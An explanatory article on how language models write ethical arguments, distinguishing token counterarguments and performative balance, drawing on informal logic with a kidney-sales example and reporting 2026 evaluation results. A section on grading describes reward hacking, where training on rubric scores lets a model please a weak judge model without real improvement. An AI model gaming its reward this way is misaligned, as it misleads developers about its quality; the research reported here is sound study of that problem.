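# Token counterarguments and performative balance in ethical arguments written by language models

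## Ethical arguments written by language models, and how they are graded

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask them moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague, whether eating meat is defensible, or whether a country should legalise assisted dying. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, note that people increasingly consult the models for moral judgment. The answer is often a short essay that takes a position, gives some reasons, and spends a few lines on the opposing view.

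Objections and replies matter a good deal in ethics because nearly every position worth defending has serious reasons against it. An *objection* is a reason against one of an argument's premises, a step in its reasoning, or its conclusion. A *reply* is a reason offered to defeat, limit or accommodate the objection. A model can write something that looks like this exchange but lacks its substance. It can do this in two ways that readers easily confuse, and an example helps to distinguish them.

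### Should the law allow people to sell a kidney?

Most people have two kidneys and can live with one, so a living person can give one away. In the United States, about 95,000 patients were waiting for a kidney when *The Morality of Kidney Sales* appeared in 2023, and each year around 9,000 people on the list died or became too sick for a transplant. Selling a kidney is illegal everywhere except Iran, according to *Kidneys for Sale*, a 2022 study of the market in the Iranian city of Mashhad.

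Wilkinson (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Sale of Human Organs*, observes that nearly all serious advocates of paying for organs argue for a regulated market. He describes a version by the bioethicists Charles Erin and John Harris, in which one public agency would buy every kidney at a reasonably generous price and distribute the kidneys by clinical need. Direct sales would stay illegal, and only citizens or residents of the area the scheme covers, such as a single state or the European Union, could sell or receive kidneys.

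The argument in favour is that regulated payment saves lives, because more people would provide kidneys, and respects choice. *The Morality of Kidney Sales* cites an estimate by the economists Gary Becker and Julio Elías that payments of between $15,000 and $30,000 would eliminate the waiting list within a few years. On the argument from choice, a ban overrides a competent adult's strong presumptive right to do as she pleases with her own body, at least where nobody else suffers substantial harm.

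Objection A is that poverty pressures sellers to consent. Poor people often have debts or a family to feed, and if selling a kidney were legal, they would face social or legal pressure to pay their bills that way. The philosopher Simon Rippon, whom Wilkinson quotes, concludes that a legal market would harm poor people by exposing them to this pressure. He thinks a high minimum price would not solve the problem, since a well-paid seller may still be selling out of desperation.

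Objection B is that payment may reduce unpaid donation. Some people now donate a kidney without payment, partly because they feel they ought to. If donors were paid, that feeling might weaken and fewer people might donate for free. Paid kidneys would then partly replace free ones instead of adding to them.

Objection A disputes the claim about choice, and objection B disputes the claim about lives. Philosophers have published replies to both, so if a model leaves either one unanswered, a lack of material is unlikely to be the reason.

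### Token counterarguments and performative balance

A *token counterargument* is an objection that a text mentions but does not answer, and that leaves the conclusion unchanged. For example, a text might say, "Some critics worry that poverty would push people into selling their kidneys, but a regulated market saves lives and should be legal." The sentence is phrased as a concession, but its reply does not address poverty. Anyone who worries about poor sellers already knows that kidneys save lives, so repeating the point gives them no reason to worry less.

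*Performative balance* is presenting several sides, or hedging a conclusion, without weighing the sides or committing to a position. For example: "Paying for kidneys could save many lives, but it also raises serious concerns about consent and unpaid donation, so the answer may ultimately depend on one's values." This sentence contains several *hedges*, wording that weakens a claim ("could", "may", "depend on"). It doesn't state a *commitment*, which is a position that a questioner can later hold the arguer to.

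An essay with a token counterargument reaches a conclusion but does not answer the objection it raises, while an essay with performative balance never reaches a conclusion. A critic can ask the defender of legal sales in the example whether she would hold the same view if most sellers turned out to be in debt, but "it may depend on one's values" offers no definite claim to challenge. The two faults also need different repairs. Training a model to take sides would remove performative balance but might leave objections as unanswered as before.

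Performative balance also differs from false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of types of bias in news writing, uses that term for presenting opposing views as equally credible despite a clear consensus or clear evidence on one side. Informed people do disagree about kidney sales, so an essay on the subject is right to give both sides, but it shows performative balance if it does nothing more.

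### Grading without an answer key

Graders can check a model's mathematics against the correct answers and its code against tests, but Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) write in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* that morally charged decisions in real life "cannot be checked against an answer key". A grader therefore has to judge the argument itself, which, they point out, requires telling a genuine moral argument from a rationalisation that only sounds plausible. This is harder when the writing is fluent. They cite experiments in which the strongest models were more persuasive in live exchange than expert human debaters who had prepared and had an incentive to win, so an argument's persuasiveness is poor evidence that it is sound.

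One response is to ask experts what a good argument on a given question should contain. *MOREBENCH* (2025) did this for a test of moral reasoning with 1,000 scenarios. For each scenario, experts wrote a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for scoring responses. The 53 experts had a background in moral philosophy, and about two thirds had doctorates. Their rubrics contain 23,018 criteria. To check whether the rubrics favoured particular conclusions, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 of the scenarios, and both sets were scored. The averages were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance, though a sample of 30 could miss a slight bias towards one side.

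If a response earns no marks for its conclusion, graders have to award marks for features of the text, and some features are much easier to see than others. Under the *MOREBENCH* instructions, experts must make each criterion objective and have it test only one thing, and reviewers must reword anything vague until it can be answered with a clear yes or no. These demands are sensible, but they suit some kinds of criterion better than others. In one scenario, a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to press on when a climber shows signs of altitude sickness, and the rubric gives credit for considering that turning back would put grant funding at risk. A grader needs only one sentence of the response to confirm that. To decide whether the response has dealt adequately with the loss of funding, the grader would have to follow the reasoning and judge whether it succeeds, and competent graders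 may disagree about that.

A *presence-based criterion* is a rubric item that a response satisfies by containing something, such as a mention of an objection. The largest group of criteria in *MOREBENCH*, 38.6% of them, falls under "Identifying", which chiefly covers whether a response picks out the relevant moral considerations. Another 24.2% concern how the response integrates those considerations and justifies the way they interact. The test rewards more than listing, since the expedition rubric gives its highest weight both to stating a clear conclusion and to explaining how the reasoning supports it. But a grader can judge whether a response mentions something far more confidently than whether its reasoning supports its conclusion.

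### From grades to training

How graders work matters more because developers use grades to train models as well as to rank them. After a model has learned to produce fluent text, its developers train it further to make its responses more useful, which requires a score that the training can raise.

In *preference training*, raters, who may be people or other models, pick the better of two responses to the same request. A second program, the *reward model*, learns from many such choices to predict which responses raters will favour, and it gives each new response a score. The language model then writes many responses, and the developers adjust it step by step to make high-scoring responses more likely.

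This process preserves very little of the raters' reasoning. One rater may prefer an essay on kidney sales because it says something useful about poor sellers, and another may prefer it because it sounds fair-minded. Both choices enter the data in the same form and push the model the same way. If fair-minded phrasing is common among the winning essays, the reward model can learn to give higher scores for that phrasing.

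*Rubric training* grades a response against a list of criteria instead of by overall impression. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) presents it as a remedy for open-ended tasks, where checking correctness alone is often not enough. Each request has its own criteria, weighted by importance. For the kidney question, one criterion might be "mentions that poverty could put pressure on sellers". In the method described in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a *judge model*, sometimes called a verifier, reads the response and marks each criterion true or false. The weighted total becomes the reward, and training then proceeds much as it does with preferences. Unlike with a reward model, anyone can read what the points are for.

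Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) grant that advantage in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but warn that a rubric is only a proxy for the quality its writers had in mind. Training adjusts the model to pass the rubric as one particular judge model applies it. *Reward hacking* occurs when the training score rises while the quality it was supposed to measure falls. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because training makes whatever scores well more frequent, and it reinforces a shortcut that earns full marks as much as a good response that does.

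Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical and scientific questions, using a weak judge model's scores as the reward, and had a panel of three stronger models score the same responses. The weak judge's scores climbed sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. This shows that a model can learn to please a weak judge without improving as much in the view of stronger ones, but none of the questions concerned ethics, so the experiment doesn't show that the same happens with moral arguments. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, who did train a model to argue about moral dilemmas, warn that the training may select for how arguments sound.

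### Evasion or honest uncertainty

If graders can more easily see that an objection is mentioned than that it is answered, training might fill moral essays with token counterarguments. Raters who like even-handedness might also encourage performative balance. Measurement is needed to show how common either pattern is in current models' answers. *MOREBENCH* examined the reasoning that two 2025 Claude models produced before answering, and often found a detached survey of considerations and a "nuanced compromise" in place of concrete steps. This is weak evidence about the answers people read today, because it comes from older models and from their reasoning rather than their finished answers.

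How common these patterns are doesn't show whether training with a reward produces them. Human writers use them too, as in student essays with a paragraph beginning "Some may argue". Models learn from human writing before any rater or rubric is involved, so they might have picked up the habit there. To attribute the habit to the reward, one would want to see it become more or less common as the reward changes.

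Performative balance is hard to tell from honest uncertainty, because an undecided answer is sometimes the right one. Someone considering kidney sales might weigh the deaths on the waiting list against the pressure on poor sellers and conclude that the answer depends on how many unpaid donors would drop out, which she does not know. She has not reached a verdict, but she has told the reader what it depends on, and a questioner can hold her to that. The *MOREBENCH* instructions allow a criterion to accept an answer that explains the trade-offs between several valid options without choosing one, more often when the model is advising a person than when it must act itself.

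Henselmans and colleagues draw on the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, who hold that a dialogue becomes pointless if one party keeps hedging, or never gives way however strong the counterargument. Their own scoring method detects when a model narrows its claim under questioning, but not whether the narrowing was justified, which they regard as a normative question that the structure of an argument cannot settle. A grader who simply counts hedges will sometimes mark down a careful answer, because careful and lazy answers can both begin with "it depends".

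## What it takes to answer an objection, and ways of only seeming to

To tell a careful "it depends" from a lazy one, a reader needs some idea of what an arguer has to do when a reasonable person disagrees with her. Researchers in informal logic, the study of arguments as people make them in editorials, essays and conversation, have worked on this question for decades. Most of their answers apply to a language model's essay with little change.

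### An argument's second tier

The logician Ralph Johnson thinks an argument involves more than the premises and conclusion that logic textbooks usually describe. In *More on arguers and their dialectical obligations*, Johnson (1999) calls these the *illative core* and adds a *dialectical tier*, in which the arguer deals with objections and rival positions. In the case for legal kidney sales, the illative core is that regulated payment saves lives and respects choice, so the law should allow it. The dialectical tier is whatever the arguer says about poor sellers and the loss of unpaid donors.

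Johnson considers arguments that try to persuade someone by giving her reasons, which is only necessary when the conclusion is open to doubt. The audience will therefore usually know of reasons on the other side, and if they are rational, they will withhold agreement until they see how the arguer deals with those reasons. Johnson also wants an arguer to be *manifestly* rational, meaning both rational and seen to be rational by her audience. She may have excellent private grounds for ignoring an objection, but an audience that cannot see them will think she is dodging it. *Responding To Objections* (2006) compares an argument to an invitation, because someone who presents one invites others to explain why they don't accept it and so takes on an obligation to respond when they do.

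The philosopher Trudy Govier found much of this persuasive, and in *Arguing Forever?* (1997) she supports it with Deanna Kuhn's interviews of 160 people, aged 14 to 70, about three disputed questions, such as what causes unemployment. Half of them could not state an objection to their own view, and between 30 and 40 per cent could not describe a position different from theirs. Kuhn asked about causes, so the figures may not carry over to moral questions. Govier values the dialectical tier partly because people who have to reply to objections must first think of some.

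Govier also noticed that Johnson had not explained what it takes to deal with an objection *well*. A reply is itself an argument, and she considers three policies for assessing it. The first is not to assess it, so that an arguer earns credit for mentioning the objection and saying anything at all in response. Govier rejects this policy as unsatisfactory and contrary to what Johnson intended. A rubric that awards a point for mentioning an objection follows this policy. The second is to check only whether the reply's reasons support its claim. The third and most demanding is to hold the reply to the full standard, including a dialectical tier of its own.

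### Does every reply need a reply?

The most demanding policy leads to a regress, which Aikin (2018) describes in *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*. Suppose every argument needs a dialectical tier. The tier consists of replies, which are themselves arguments, so each reply needs a tier of its own. Establishing a single conclusion would then take infinitely many arguments. Govier compares this to "a staircase that mounts forever". In the kidney case, the advocate might propose paying sellers in instalments so that creditors have less reason to press them. A critic objects that lenders would advance money against the instalments, the advocate proposes banning such loans, the critic predicts a black market in them, and so on.

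Johnson (2002), in *The Dialectical Tier Revisited*, gives three answers to the regress problem. First, fully developed arguments have the extra tier, but many ordinary arguments can do without it, and he admits that his own book was confusing on this point. Second, premises raise the same problem, since a critic can demand a reason for each premise and then a reason for that reason. Nobody concludes that it is impossible to argue from premises, so whatever stops that regress should stop this one. Aikin likes this parallel because the regress of reasons is an ancient problem in the theory of knowledge, and each of the standard solutions may carry over. Third, Johnson specifies more carefully which objections an arguer must take up.

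The parallel with premises shows that Johnson faces no worse a problem than anyone else who argues, but it doesn't show when an arguer can stop answering objections. His 1999 paper helps more with this by separating writing an argument from revising it. While writing, the arguer has to deal with the objections her audience can reasonably expect her to know. When revising, she has to deal with the ones people have actually raised, which are limited in number at any given time. Govier reaches a similar position by judging a case as it stands at a particular date. A good case may become incomplete the next day because someone has thought of a new objection. This doesn't much bother her, since she thinks few questions worth arguing about are ever finally settled.

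*Epistemic and dialectical regress* (2009) argues that every assertion needs defending when someone challenges it, and that the resulting regress is not a real worry. Opponents of this view, including the philosophers Jonathan Adler and Robert Brandom, hold that some claims need no defence against a mere request for justification. Live discussions also need a stopping point, and Godden quotes Erik Krabbe on the difficulty of finding one, since the rules must prevent endless discussion without letting either side curb the other's right to criticise.

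The regress matters little when assessing a single essay. A reader can fairly ask a writer who raises an objection for one reasoned reply without asking for replies to every objection that might follow. The part of Govier's worry that remains is that somebody still has to judge whether the reply is any good.

### Which objections need an answer

Even one round of replies can take too much time. Johnson quotes an email in which the philosopher John Searle remarked that if he responded to everybody who objected to his views, he would have time for nothing else. Johnson therefore lets one reply serve for everyone who raises the same objection, and requires replies only to *serious* objections. An objection is serious if the critic supports it with reasoning, if it appears to show that the argument is wrong, and if it is directed at a premise on which the argument depends heavily. Objection A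 in the kidney case, that poverty pressures sellers to consent, meets all three conditions. Simon Rippon gives reasons for it, and if he is right, it undermines the claim about choice, one of the two claims that support the conclusion. By Johnson's standard, the bare remark that selling organs is disgusting doesn't require a reply, because no reasoning supports it.

Govier gives more weight to the audience. She thinks an arguer should answer logically damaging objections, but also silly ones that the audience takes seriously. Johnson warns that a prominent objection may be weak, though he too expects writers to deal with the standard objections to their position. For instance, many readers will worry that only the rich could afford a legally sold kidney. This objection is weak against Erin and Harris's scheme, which distributes kidneys according to clinical need, but a sensible writer would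 still answer it in a clause.

An arguer should not choose which objections to answer by convenience. In *More on Arguers and Their Dialectical Obligations*, Johnson (2001) imagines someone with more objections than she can handle, who might answer only those she can dispose of or only those that interest her. He finds both policies unsatisfactory because the more demanding criticisms reveal more about an argument's worth.

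### Critical questions and commitments

Douglas Walton's *argumentation schemes* are a more systematic way to find the objections that matter. Godden and Walton (2007) describe them as stereotypical patterns of defeasible reasoning, meaning reasoning whose conclusion holds unless further information overturns it. Each scheme comes with standard *critical questions* that an argument of that type must be able to answer.

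The scheme for arguing from expert opinion has six critical questions: how credible the expert is, whether the subject is within her field, what exactly she asserted, whether she is personally reliable, whether other experts agree, and whether her assertion is based on evidence. The kidney case uses this scheme when it relies on an estimate by the economists Becker and Elías of the price that would clear the waiting list. If a critic asks whether other economists agree, the burden of proof moves back to the arguer, and the estimate loses its weight unless the arguer has a satisfactory answer. The arguer can move on from a complaint that economists are cold-hearted, because it raises none of the six questions.

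This keeps the list of required replies short and ties each one to something the arguer has said, but it doesn't guarantee that the list is complete. Theorists also disagree about whether the questions are standards that every argument of a given type must meet or only guides for critics. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, notes that the method is inductive: it abstracts schemes from groups of similar arguments. A list of questions built from past arguments could easily miss an unusual objection. For example, a general question about bad consequences would point a writer towards poor sellers, but not towards Rippon's idea that a person can be worse off for having an extra option.

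Questions are of little use against someone who never takes a position. *Commitment in Dialogue* (Walton and Krabbe, 1995) is about when others may hold an arguer to what she has said and when she may take it back without breaking the rules of the discussion. *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (Walton, 1993) describes two parties who take on and retract commitments as they reason together. Retracting can be proper. If the advocate of kidney sales hears objection A and says that she now supports sales only with protection for people in debt, her critic knows what has changed and can question the new position. An evasive advocate says that she never had poor people in mind, and a few minutes later defends a market open to everyone. A still more evasive one uses only phrases such as "reasonable people may see merit in payment", which commit her to nothing she would need to retract.

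### Attacking the conclusion or cutting the link

Two serious objections to the same argument can require different replies. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of *defeater*, information that defeats a reason for believing something (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Defeasible Reasoning*). A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion, which may still be true.

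Suppose a wall looks red, which is a reason to think it is red. If the person who painted it says it is white, her testimony rebuts that conclusion by giving a reason to think it false. If a red lamp turns out to be shining on the wall, the discovery undercuts the original reason. The wall's appearance no longer settles its colour, but the wall may still be red, since a red wall would also look red in that light.

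Objection A has an undercutting version and a rebutting version. In the undercutting version, the advocate argues that the sale respects the seller's choice because she agreed to it, and the critic replies that people under heavy financial pressure agree to things they would otherwise refuse, so her agreement is weaker evidence of this than it seems. In the rebutting version, which is closer to Rippon's own argument, exposure to the pressure is itself a harm, even to a woman who resists her creditors and keeps her kidney, and is therefore a reason against legalisation. Counselling sellers before they sign might help with the undercutting version, but it does nothing for a woman who never gets that far.

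Aikin extends the scheme to replies. A *restoring* reply removes the defeater so that the original reason counts again, while a *reestablishing* reply lets the defeater stand and supports the conclusion with new information. In his example, a witness seems to have a motive to lie, and one can either show that the report of the motive was mistaken or find more credible witnesses. Against objection A, a restoring reply would show that a well-designed scheme removes the pressure, so that a seller's agreement counts again. A reestablishing reply would grant that consent under pressure proves little and support legal sales on other grounds.

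"But regulated payment saves lives" may look like a reply that reestablishes the argument, but it adds no new information. To reply, the advocate would have to give the critic something new to dispute by comparing the two sides, for example by claiming that several thousand deaths a year are worse than the pressure a regulated scheme would put on people in debt.

### A test for replies

Johnson's 2002 paper derives three criteria for a dialectical tier by asking how John Stuart Mill might have gone wrong in *On Liberty*. Mill argues that anyone who silences an opinion assumes his own infallibility. He considers the objection that a government banning false opinions assumes no more infallibility than it does in any other decision, and replies that it assumes very much more. Mill could have misstated the objection, answered it badly, or ignored a more important one, so Johnson's criteria are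 accuracy, adequacy and appropriateness. Johnson thinks the ordinary standards for judging premises can settle whether a reply is adequate. Govier had already considered this approach and was not entirely satisfied, since a well-supported reply may still face strong objections, but it is enough for judging a single objection and reply.

Govier pointed out that Johnson's original account also left out the possibility that a good objection should change the arguer's conclusion. Combining this possibility with the points about targets and commitments gives the following test, which none of these authors states in this form.

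1. The writer puts the objection in a strong form and aims it at something she has stated, normally a premise.
2. Her reply gives a reason that the objector would have to deal with. If true, the reason would weaken the objection, and the objector has not already granted it.
3. The reader can see what happens to the conclusion as a result: it stays, narrows or falls.

A reply to objection A that passes might read like this:

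> The case for legal kidney sales rests partly on the claim that a ban overrides a competent adult's choice. But a market may override poor people's choices more than a ban does. Today a woman in debt can keep both kidneys without explaining herself to anyone. Once a kidney has a legal price, her creditors and relatives can ask why she hasn't sold one, and a higher price gives them more reason to ask. How hard they can press her depends on how soon the money arrives and who can claim it. The agency that buys the kidneys could pay in equal instalments over ten years, and the law could forbid creditors, courts and benefit offices to treat a kidney as an asset. A sale would then do little to help her pay this month's rent. But no law can stop a family from pressing her, so the claim about choice fails for some sellers, and the case for sales has to rest mainly on the lives that extra kidneys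 would save. That supports a narrower conclusion, that the law should allow sales to a single agency on these terms and end the scheme if most sellers still turn out to be in serious debt.

The objection includes its most awkward point, that a better price makes the pressure worse, and it challenges a premise stated in the opening sentence. The reply doesn't repeat anything the critic has already accepted. To reject the reply, she would have to argue that instalments fail to relieve the pressure, perhaps because lenders would advance money against them. The conclusion is narrower as a result, and its last clause specifies what evidence would defeat it.

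Passing the test shows only that the writer has engaged with the objection. The reply could still be wrong. People usually value money less if they have to wait ten years for it, so an agency that spreads the payment might attract fewer sellers than Becker and Elías estimated. The critic could win the argument by pressing that point.

### Ways of only seeming to answer

Some attempts to answer an objection fail because the reply is missing or empty. In the plainest case, the writer only mentions the objection, as in "There are also concerns about the exploitation of poor sellers." A writer can also dismiss the objection with a label, as in "The worry about poverty is simply paternalism." The word "paternalism" may point towards a real reply, but the writer has not given it. Skilled philosophers also dismiss objections without giving reasons. L. Jonathan Cohen attacked the idea of "illocutionary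 force", roughly the act a speaker performs in saying something, such as promising or warning. Searle, who depended on the idea, replied in a 1968 footnote that Cohen's conclusion seemed unwarranted, but gave no grounds. Johnson calls that response far short of adequate.

Repeating the thesis is harder to spot because the sentence looks like a reply: "Poverty may push some people to sell, but adults have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies." But the critic disputes whether a sale under such pressure is really the seller's own decision.

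In other cases the writer answers a different objection from the one raised. Politicians often do this in Parliament. In *Burden of Proof*, a questioner asks why the government has singled out his constituents for savage cutbacks, and is told that the government is doing its best to retrain employees and proceed humanely. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why his constituents were chosen. An equivalent in the kidney debate is "Critics fear that poor people would feel forced to sell, but the agency would distribute kidneys by need." Distribution by need helps patients who can't afford a kidney, but it doesn't relieve the pressure on poor people to sell one.

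A writer can also choose a weak version of the objection to answer, as in "Some opponents call every kidney sale organ theft, but theft involves no consent." *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) explains that Talisse and Aikin's *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006) recognises two forms of the fallacy. The writer either misrepresents a particular opponent's argument or misrepresents the state of the debate by choosing a relatively weak opponent to criticise.

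*Straw man* (Aikin and Casey, 2017) calls the selective form the *weak man* and adds a *hollow man*. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) points out that a weak man can be an accurate account of a real argument, whereas a hollow man is an argument nobody has made. Phrases like "some may argue" make hollow men easy to produce, because they don't commit the writer to having found anyone who argues that way. There is nothing wrong with answering a bad argument that someone has really made, and *The weak man*, a post on the philosophy blog The Non Sequitur, notes that there are plenty of them. The post places the fallacy in the final step, when the writer treats the defeat of the weak argument as the defeat of the strong one. In the organ-theft example, that step would be a sentence such as "The case against payment therefore fails."

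The remaining failures concern the conclusion. A writer can concede the objection without adjusting her argument: "Many poor sellers would not be choosing freely. Even so, the law should allow sales, because it should respect people's choices." She has given up the premise and kept the conclusion that depended on it. Or she can list the sides without weighing them: "Supporters point to the lives saved, while critics point to pressure on the poor and the loss of unpaid donors." She can also reach a conclusion too vague to be wrong, such as "Any policy should balance saving lives with protecting vulnerable people," which a government could say whether it banned kidney sales or legalised them.

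### Treating disagreement as a verdict

Some writers go beyond listing the sides and infer from experts' disagreement that the answer must lie somewhere in between. Scott Aikin and John Casey call this mistake *bothsiderism*. They define a bothsiderist as someone who takes the existence of disagreement as evidence that people should compromise, suspend judgement or go on discussing the issue. Earlier theorists explained the mistake as a shift from one type of dialogue to another, but Aikin and Casey object that this doesn't explain why anyone would find it persuasive. They classify it as a fallacy about argumentation itself, because the bothsiderist reasons from the existence of a dispute and ignores the reasons the parties give.

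All three versions can appear in the debate over paying kidney donors. A writer might recommend a compromise, such as "Ethicists are divided, so the fair solution is to pay only for a donor's funeral", without checking whether funeral payments would avoid anyone's objection. The writer might instead suspend judgement ("Ethicists are divided, so no one can say") or postpone it ("this calls for an ongoing conversation"). Casey's *Bothsiderism* traces the phrase "both sides" to mockery of a journalistic habit of putting neutrality before everything else. The same habit would suit an essay writer who wants to offend no reader.

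Disagreement has some value as evidence. If people who have studied Iran's kidney market for years still disagree about its effects on sellers, an outsider has some reason to be cautious. But to get from that disagreement to a verdict, she has to say which premise the experts disagree about and whether the conclusion depends on it.

Kuhn's interviews suggest that many readers would not notice if that step were missing. According to Govier, 61 of the 160 people Kuhn interviewed were wholly or mainly *multiplists*, who think that everyone has a point of view and no answer is correct. Only 13 mainly held that some answers are better than others, though not certain, and that argument can help people find the better ones. A multiplist can accept "it depends on one's values" as a conclusion, which may be part of the phrase's appeal.

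### Earned and empty hedges

Pollock's distinction helps show when a noncommittal answer is right, as it sometimes is. An undercutting objection leaves the conclusion open, so if it succeeds and the arguer has no other support, she should suspend judgement. Suppose objection A has undercut the claim about choice, and nobody knows whether payment would drive away more donors than it attracts. Someone who then declines to say whether sales should be legal has followed the argument correctly.

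A conditional conclusion can be better still, such as "Payment saves lives as long as it attracts more donors than it drives away." If an agency bought 1,000 kidneys a year and 300 people who would have donated for free decided not to, there would be 700 more kidneys. If 1,000 dropped out, there would be no gain, and the claim that payment saves lives would fail. The conditional version is a definite position, and a researcher could test it.

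Short answers also have a good defence. Johnson's 2001 paper makes the arguer's obligations depend on the setting, so that she must do more in a book than in a journal article, and more in an article than in a ten-page conference paper. *Some Critical Questions About Critical Questions* adds that people arguing in everyday life hardly ever state all their premises, because the full set would tire the listener. Someone who asks a chatbot for its view in two sentences can't reasonably complain if the reply to objection A takes up half a sentence. For example, the conclusion "The law should allow sales only if creditors can't touch the money" has already been narrowed in response to the objection.

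Some objections deserve only a mention. Aikin quotes Adler's view that an arguer with good reason to think an objection fails may dismiss it without explaining why, because a duty to answer everything would be too burdensome and would harm inquiry. Aikin replies with the case of an expert who would waste her time discussing a hearer's objections, because she knows them well and knows that they fail. The hearer doesn't know this, so the expert's silence looks like dogmatism to her. Each has a point, and a clause is often enough to satisfy both. For example, the objection that only the rich could afford kidneys can be answered by adding that the agency would distribute them by need.

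A reply can also go wrong by inappropriately rebuilding the other side's argument into a stronger one, which Aikin and Casey (2016) call an *iron man* fallacy in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*. Van Laar and Krabbe study what a critic owes when she calls a position into doubt without defending one of her own.

A hedge is earned only if it states what the answer depends on; otherwise it is empty. Govier calls an objection *mild* if it shows only that a position needs qualifying, and a hedge can fully answer such an objection. If a critic points out that some people would not sell a kidney at any price, changing "people would sell" to "many people would sell" is a sufficient reply.

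Even "it depends on your values" can be a legitimate conclusion if the writer says which values it depends on and how. Someone who thinks the state must never expose poor people to a new kind of pressure should oppose a kidney market however many lives it saves, while someone who gives priority to preventing deaths should support it if it brings in enough kidneys. A reader can recognize her own view in that answer, or object that it leaves out other positions.

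A writer can satisfy the rule by naming a factor that makes no difference to her conclusion. For example, "It depends on how carefully the law is drafted" sounds specific, but it is true of nearly every law. To check whether her conclusion depends on the factor, a reader can ask whether the conclusion would change if the factor turned out the other way.

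## How current models' moral arguments hold up

The most direct way to measure how often models write token counterarguments would be to collect their essays on moral questions, mark every objection, and check whether it gets a reply that the objector would have to deal with. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measure related things, but none was designed to make this count. They cover how well models answer objections raised by someone else, whether models connect the considerations they name, and how firmly their essays take a side.

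### Questioning a model about its own argument

A model's replies to objections are easiest to study when the researcher supplies the objections. Henselmans and colleagues did this with Walton's argumentation schemes, so the questions a model had to answer depended on the kind of argument it gave. They used 200 highly ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice, a collection of moral scenarios, because justifying a verdict is trivial when one option is clearly better. They left out the two possible actions that MoralChoice lists for each dilemma, so a model could give any verdict, including a conditional one.

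Each of nine models went through four phases:

1. The model gives a verdict on the dilemma. The researchers keep two texts, the reasoning that the model produced before its verdict and the justification it offers the reader, and put each through the remaining phases separately.
2. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides which argumentation scheme the text mainly uses. It chooses from thirteen schemes that suit moral argument, or from about 45 others if none of those fits. It then rewords that scheme's critical questions so that they refer to the people and stakes in the dilemma.
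3. The model answers each question. Its answers make up its defence.
4. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the defence independently.

Suppose a model defends regulated kidney sales because they would save lives. This is an argument from consequences, and one of its critical questions is whether other consequences support the opposite conclusion. Here, that question might be "Would payment lead some people who now donate for free to stop?" Repeating that extra kidneys save lives would not answer it, so the model has to address unpaid donors.

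The judges score each answer on Govier's three criteria for a good argument. The premises should be acceptable (reasonable to believe) and relevant to the conclusion. Together they should also give adequate grounds, or enough reason to accept the conclusion. Adequate grounds are the hardest to supply. "Counselling would help some sellers resist their creditors" is believable and bears on whether sellers choose freely, but it isn't enough to show that they do. On the converted scale, an answer gets 0 for a criterion it doesn't meet, 0.5 for one it partly meets and 1 for one it fully meets.

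The judges then score the whole defence for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency. Sufficiency here means that the defence deals adequately with all the questioning. A defence fails if it gets the lowest mark on any of these, or on any criterion for an individual answer. The judges also record whether the model held a stable position, but this doesn't count towards failure, since changing one's mind can be the right response to a good question.

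Two judges scoring two texts from each of nine models on 200 dilemmas would give 7,200 scored defences. The actual total was 6,778, because 400 were unavailable due to GPT-5.4's developer encrypting its reasoning, and another 22 were lost to refusals and technical errors.

### Few outright failures and few complete answers

Of those scored defences, 18.2% failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 produced 67.8% of the failures, and the other seven models had a combined failure rate of about 8%.

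| Model | Defences that failed | Average score | Sufficiency of the whole defence (stated justification only) | Stability of position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
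| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

The defences failed mainly on grounds and overall sufficiency. Llama 3.3 failed on the grounds of individual answers in 46.9% of its defences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on overall sufficiency in 51.1% of its defences. Failures on relevance stayed below 0.5% for every model, and failures on acceptability were also very rare.

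In the study by Henselmans and colleagues, the typical defence addressed the questions but left something important unanswered, even though answering them was the model's only task in that phase. Seven of the nine models average between 0.48 and 0.61 on sufficiency, and the scoring guide gives 0.5 to a defence that engages with a challenge without resolving it. DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never got the lowest mark for a whole defence, so its average of 0.54 means that the judges gave nearly all of its defences the middle mark. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that models can comfortably defend their reasoning because every model's overall average is well above 0.5, but those averages are raised by relevance, on which individual answers score close to 1 for every model.

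Some of those questions may have no full answer because the researchers chose the dilemmas for their ambiguity. They also ran the reasoning models at a low effort setting, which may have lowered the scores.

The two judges, which were also models, agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and human review settled the 352 disagreements. Because most defences pass, much of that agreement could arise by chance. Two judges who each failed 18% of defences at random would agree about 70% of the time. The judges also disagreed most about the models that failed most often, on 29% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's defences and 30% of Llama 3.3's. Llama 3.3 often did not follow the formatting that separated its reasoning from its answer, so its failures partly reflect a processing error.

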